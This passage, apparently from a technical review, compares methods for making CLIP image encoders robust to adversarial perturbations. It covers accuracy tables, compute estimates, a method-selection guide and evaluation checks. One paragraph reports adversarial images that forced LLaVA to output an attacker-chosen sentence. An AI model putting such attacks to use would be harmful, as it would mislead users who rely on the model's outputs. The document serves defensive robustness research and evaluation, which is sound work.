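The gain from captions is less certain on ViT-L/14. Across 12 other datasets, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%). The robust ranking again depends on PCAM, since QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5% when that dataset is excluded.

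### Continuing CLIP's own training

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also replaces ImageNet. Its method, AdvFLYP, resumes CLIP's contrastive training on a million image-text pairs from the web. For each batch of 256, PGD perturbs all the images together so that they match their own texts less well, and the update then restores the match. The full version adds two penalties. One limits how far the attacked image's embedding moves, and the other limits changes in the probabilities with which the model matches images to texts.

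The researchers trained ViT-B/32 with this method and several earlier ones, using a perturbation limit of 1/255, and tested the resulting models on 14 datasets. PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA when the model's class probabilities differ from those of the original model.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
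| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

The paper attributes AdvFLYP's advantage to following CLIP's pretraining in both data and loss, but its experiments suggest that the text matters most. With both penalties added, TeCoA reached 33.9%, contrastive training on ImageNet images with written captions reached 36.9%, and contrastive training on web images with their texts reached 37.7%. About three of the four points gained therefore came with the captions, and less than one with the change of images. The contrastive loss didn't help on its own. With plain class names, it reached 31.2%, a point below TeCoA.

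A further experiment separates the effect of the training images from that of the attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images lowered average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets from 62.0% to 60.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of web images with texts left it at 62.1%. TeCoA lost more than ten points, so most of its loss must have a cause other than the training images.

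### Where the results disagree

The AdvFLYP paper reports that FARE is 11 points behind TeCoA in robust accuracy, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found them about equal with the same encoder and the same training and test budgets. The datasets differ, which affects the absolute figures, but a gap this large probably comes from differences in training. The AdvFLYP researchers used two attack steps instead of ten, a learning rate ten times higher and batches twice as large.

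Using only two attack steps probably hurts FARE more than TeCoA. FARE's loss is flat at the clean image, so the direction of the first step depends heavily on the random starting point, and only later steps turn towards the most damaging direction. With TeCoA's loss, even one step does damage. FARE's high clean accuracy in this test is also consistent with training on weak attacks.

When Khodabandeh and colleagues ran FARE with ten attack steps, its robust accuracy came within 2.4 points of the figure that Schlarmann and colleagues report. The AdvFLYP comparison is therefore good evidence that FARE works badly with a two-step attack, but weak evidence about label-free training in general. Nobody has yet compared AdvFLYP with a FARE encoder trained with the original settings.

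### Does FARE cost 0.2% of CLIP's training?

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE takes about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The pass counts in the previous section give a slightly lower figure of 0.16%. If one forward pass counts as one unit, FARE uses one unit per image for the frozen encoder's target, 20 for the ten attack steps and three for the weight update. These 24 units per image add up to 61 million over two epochs of ImageNet. CLIP's image encoder used three units for each of its 12.8 billion passes, or 38 billion in all. Including CLIP's text encoder would lower FARE's share further.

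The estimate is right, but FARE's low compute requirement has little to do with labels. TeCoA runs the same attack for the same number of epochs and skips only the frozen encoder's pass, so it uses 23 units per image. Both methods need little compute because they start from a pretrained encoder. FARE's 28 million passes equal 22 epochs of ordinary ImageNet training.

Generating captions can take far more GPU time than fine-tuning. In the QT-AFT experiments, fine-tuning ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one A100 GPU, and ViT-L/14 took six days on four. Captioning ImageNet took ten days on two GPUs, or 48 times the GPU time of fine-tuning the smaller encoder. A smaller captioning model took three days on one GPU and gave nearly the same accuracy.

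### Choosing a method

The choice between supervised and label-free fine-tuning depends on how many tasks the model must do, how many labels there are, how good the available encoder is and how large an attack the model must withstand.

1. Set the budget the model must withstand, and measure the pretrained encoder's clean accuracy on every task. FARE and LORE copy the encoder's mistakes, so a task on which it already does badly needs labels or a different encoder.
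2. For a single task with plenty of labels, use supervised training. The most robust ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison beats the FARE version of ViT-L/14 by 8 points on clean images and 29 points under attacks at 4/255. When starting from an ordinary pretrained network, raise the attack budget gradually. For small images such as CIFAR-10's, train from scratch and add generated images if the computation is affordable.
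3. For a single task with few labels and no suitable encoder, pretrain on the unlabelled images with a contrastive method, then use pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, this came within about two points of supervised robust accuracy with 1% of the labels.
4. If the encoder has to serve several tasks, classes that nobody has chosen yet, or a language model that reads its embeddings, use FARE with ten attack steps. Choose LORE for training budgets above 4/255, where FARE loses much of its clean accuracy. Include unlabelled images from the places where the encoder will be used, as Kira and colleagues suggest.
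5. If one of several tasks has labels, add the supervised loss to FARE's. If none has, captions may improve robustness, but they are worth trying only after plain FARE has fallen short.
6. Try more than one training budget. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 made TiTok 11 points more robust at 4/255, averaged over four datasets, for 2.4 points of clean accuracy. UniTok, a larger tokenizer, gained 14 points over three datasets and lost 4.6. CLIP's ViT-B/32 gained almost nothing from such an increase under FARE, so results from one encoder don't carry over to another.

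### Checks before accepting a model

Comparing clean accuracy with the original encoder's on each task separately reveals losses that an average can hide. FARE at 2/255 lowers ViT-L/14's average clean accuracy over the 13 datasets by six points, but on satellite images it lowers accuracy from 62.6% to 25.4%. A robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy is another warning sign because, as with PCAM, the model may be giving every image the same answer.

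Robustness tests should attack the complete system using the correct labels, even if training used none. An attack that only pushes the embeddings away from their original position takes less compute, but it can miss most of the errors. After label-free training at 4/255, UniTok had 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet under such an attack at 4/255, but only 10.5% under AutoAttack.

PGD with a few steps isn't enough either. TGA-ZSR, a supervised method that guides training with attention maps, scored 37.9% under ten-step PGD in the AdvFLYP comparison and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Attacks on language models may need many more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder at 2/255, trying to make it output a sentence of their choice. They succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all cases with 10,000. It is also better to run the attack in 32-bit arithmetic, since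 the QT-AFT researchers found it considerably stronger than in 16-bit.

It helps to test an encoder at both the required budget and twice that budget. An encoder that is robust at 2/255 may fail at 4/255, as FARE's results show, and a real attacker may not keep to the limit.

All of these tests need labelled images, so every task needs some set aside. With 1,000 labelled images, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus three points. Choosing between two encoders whose robust accuracies differ by less than that takes more images.
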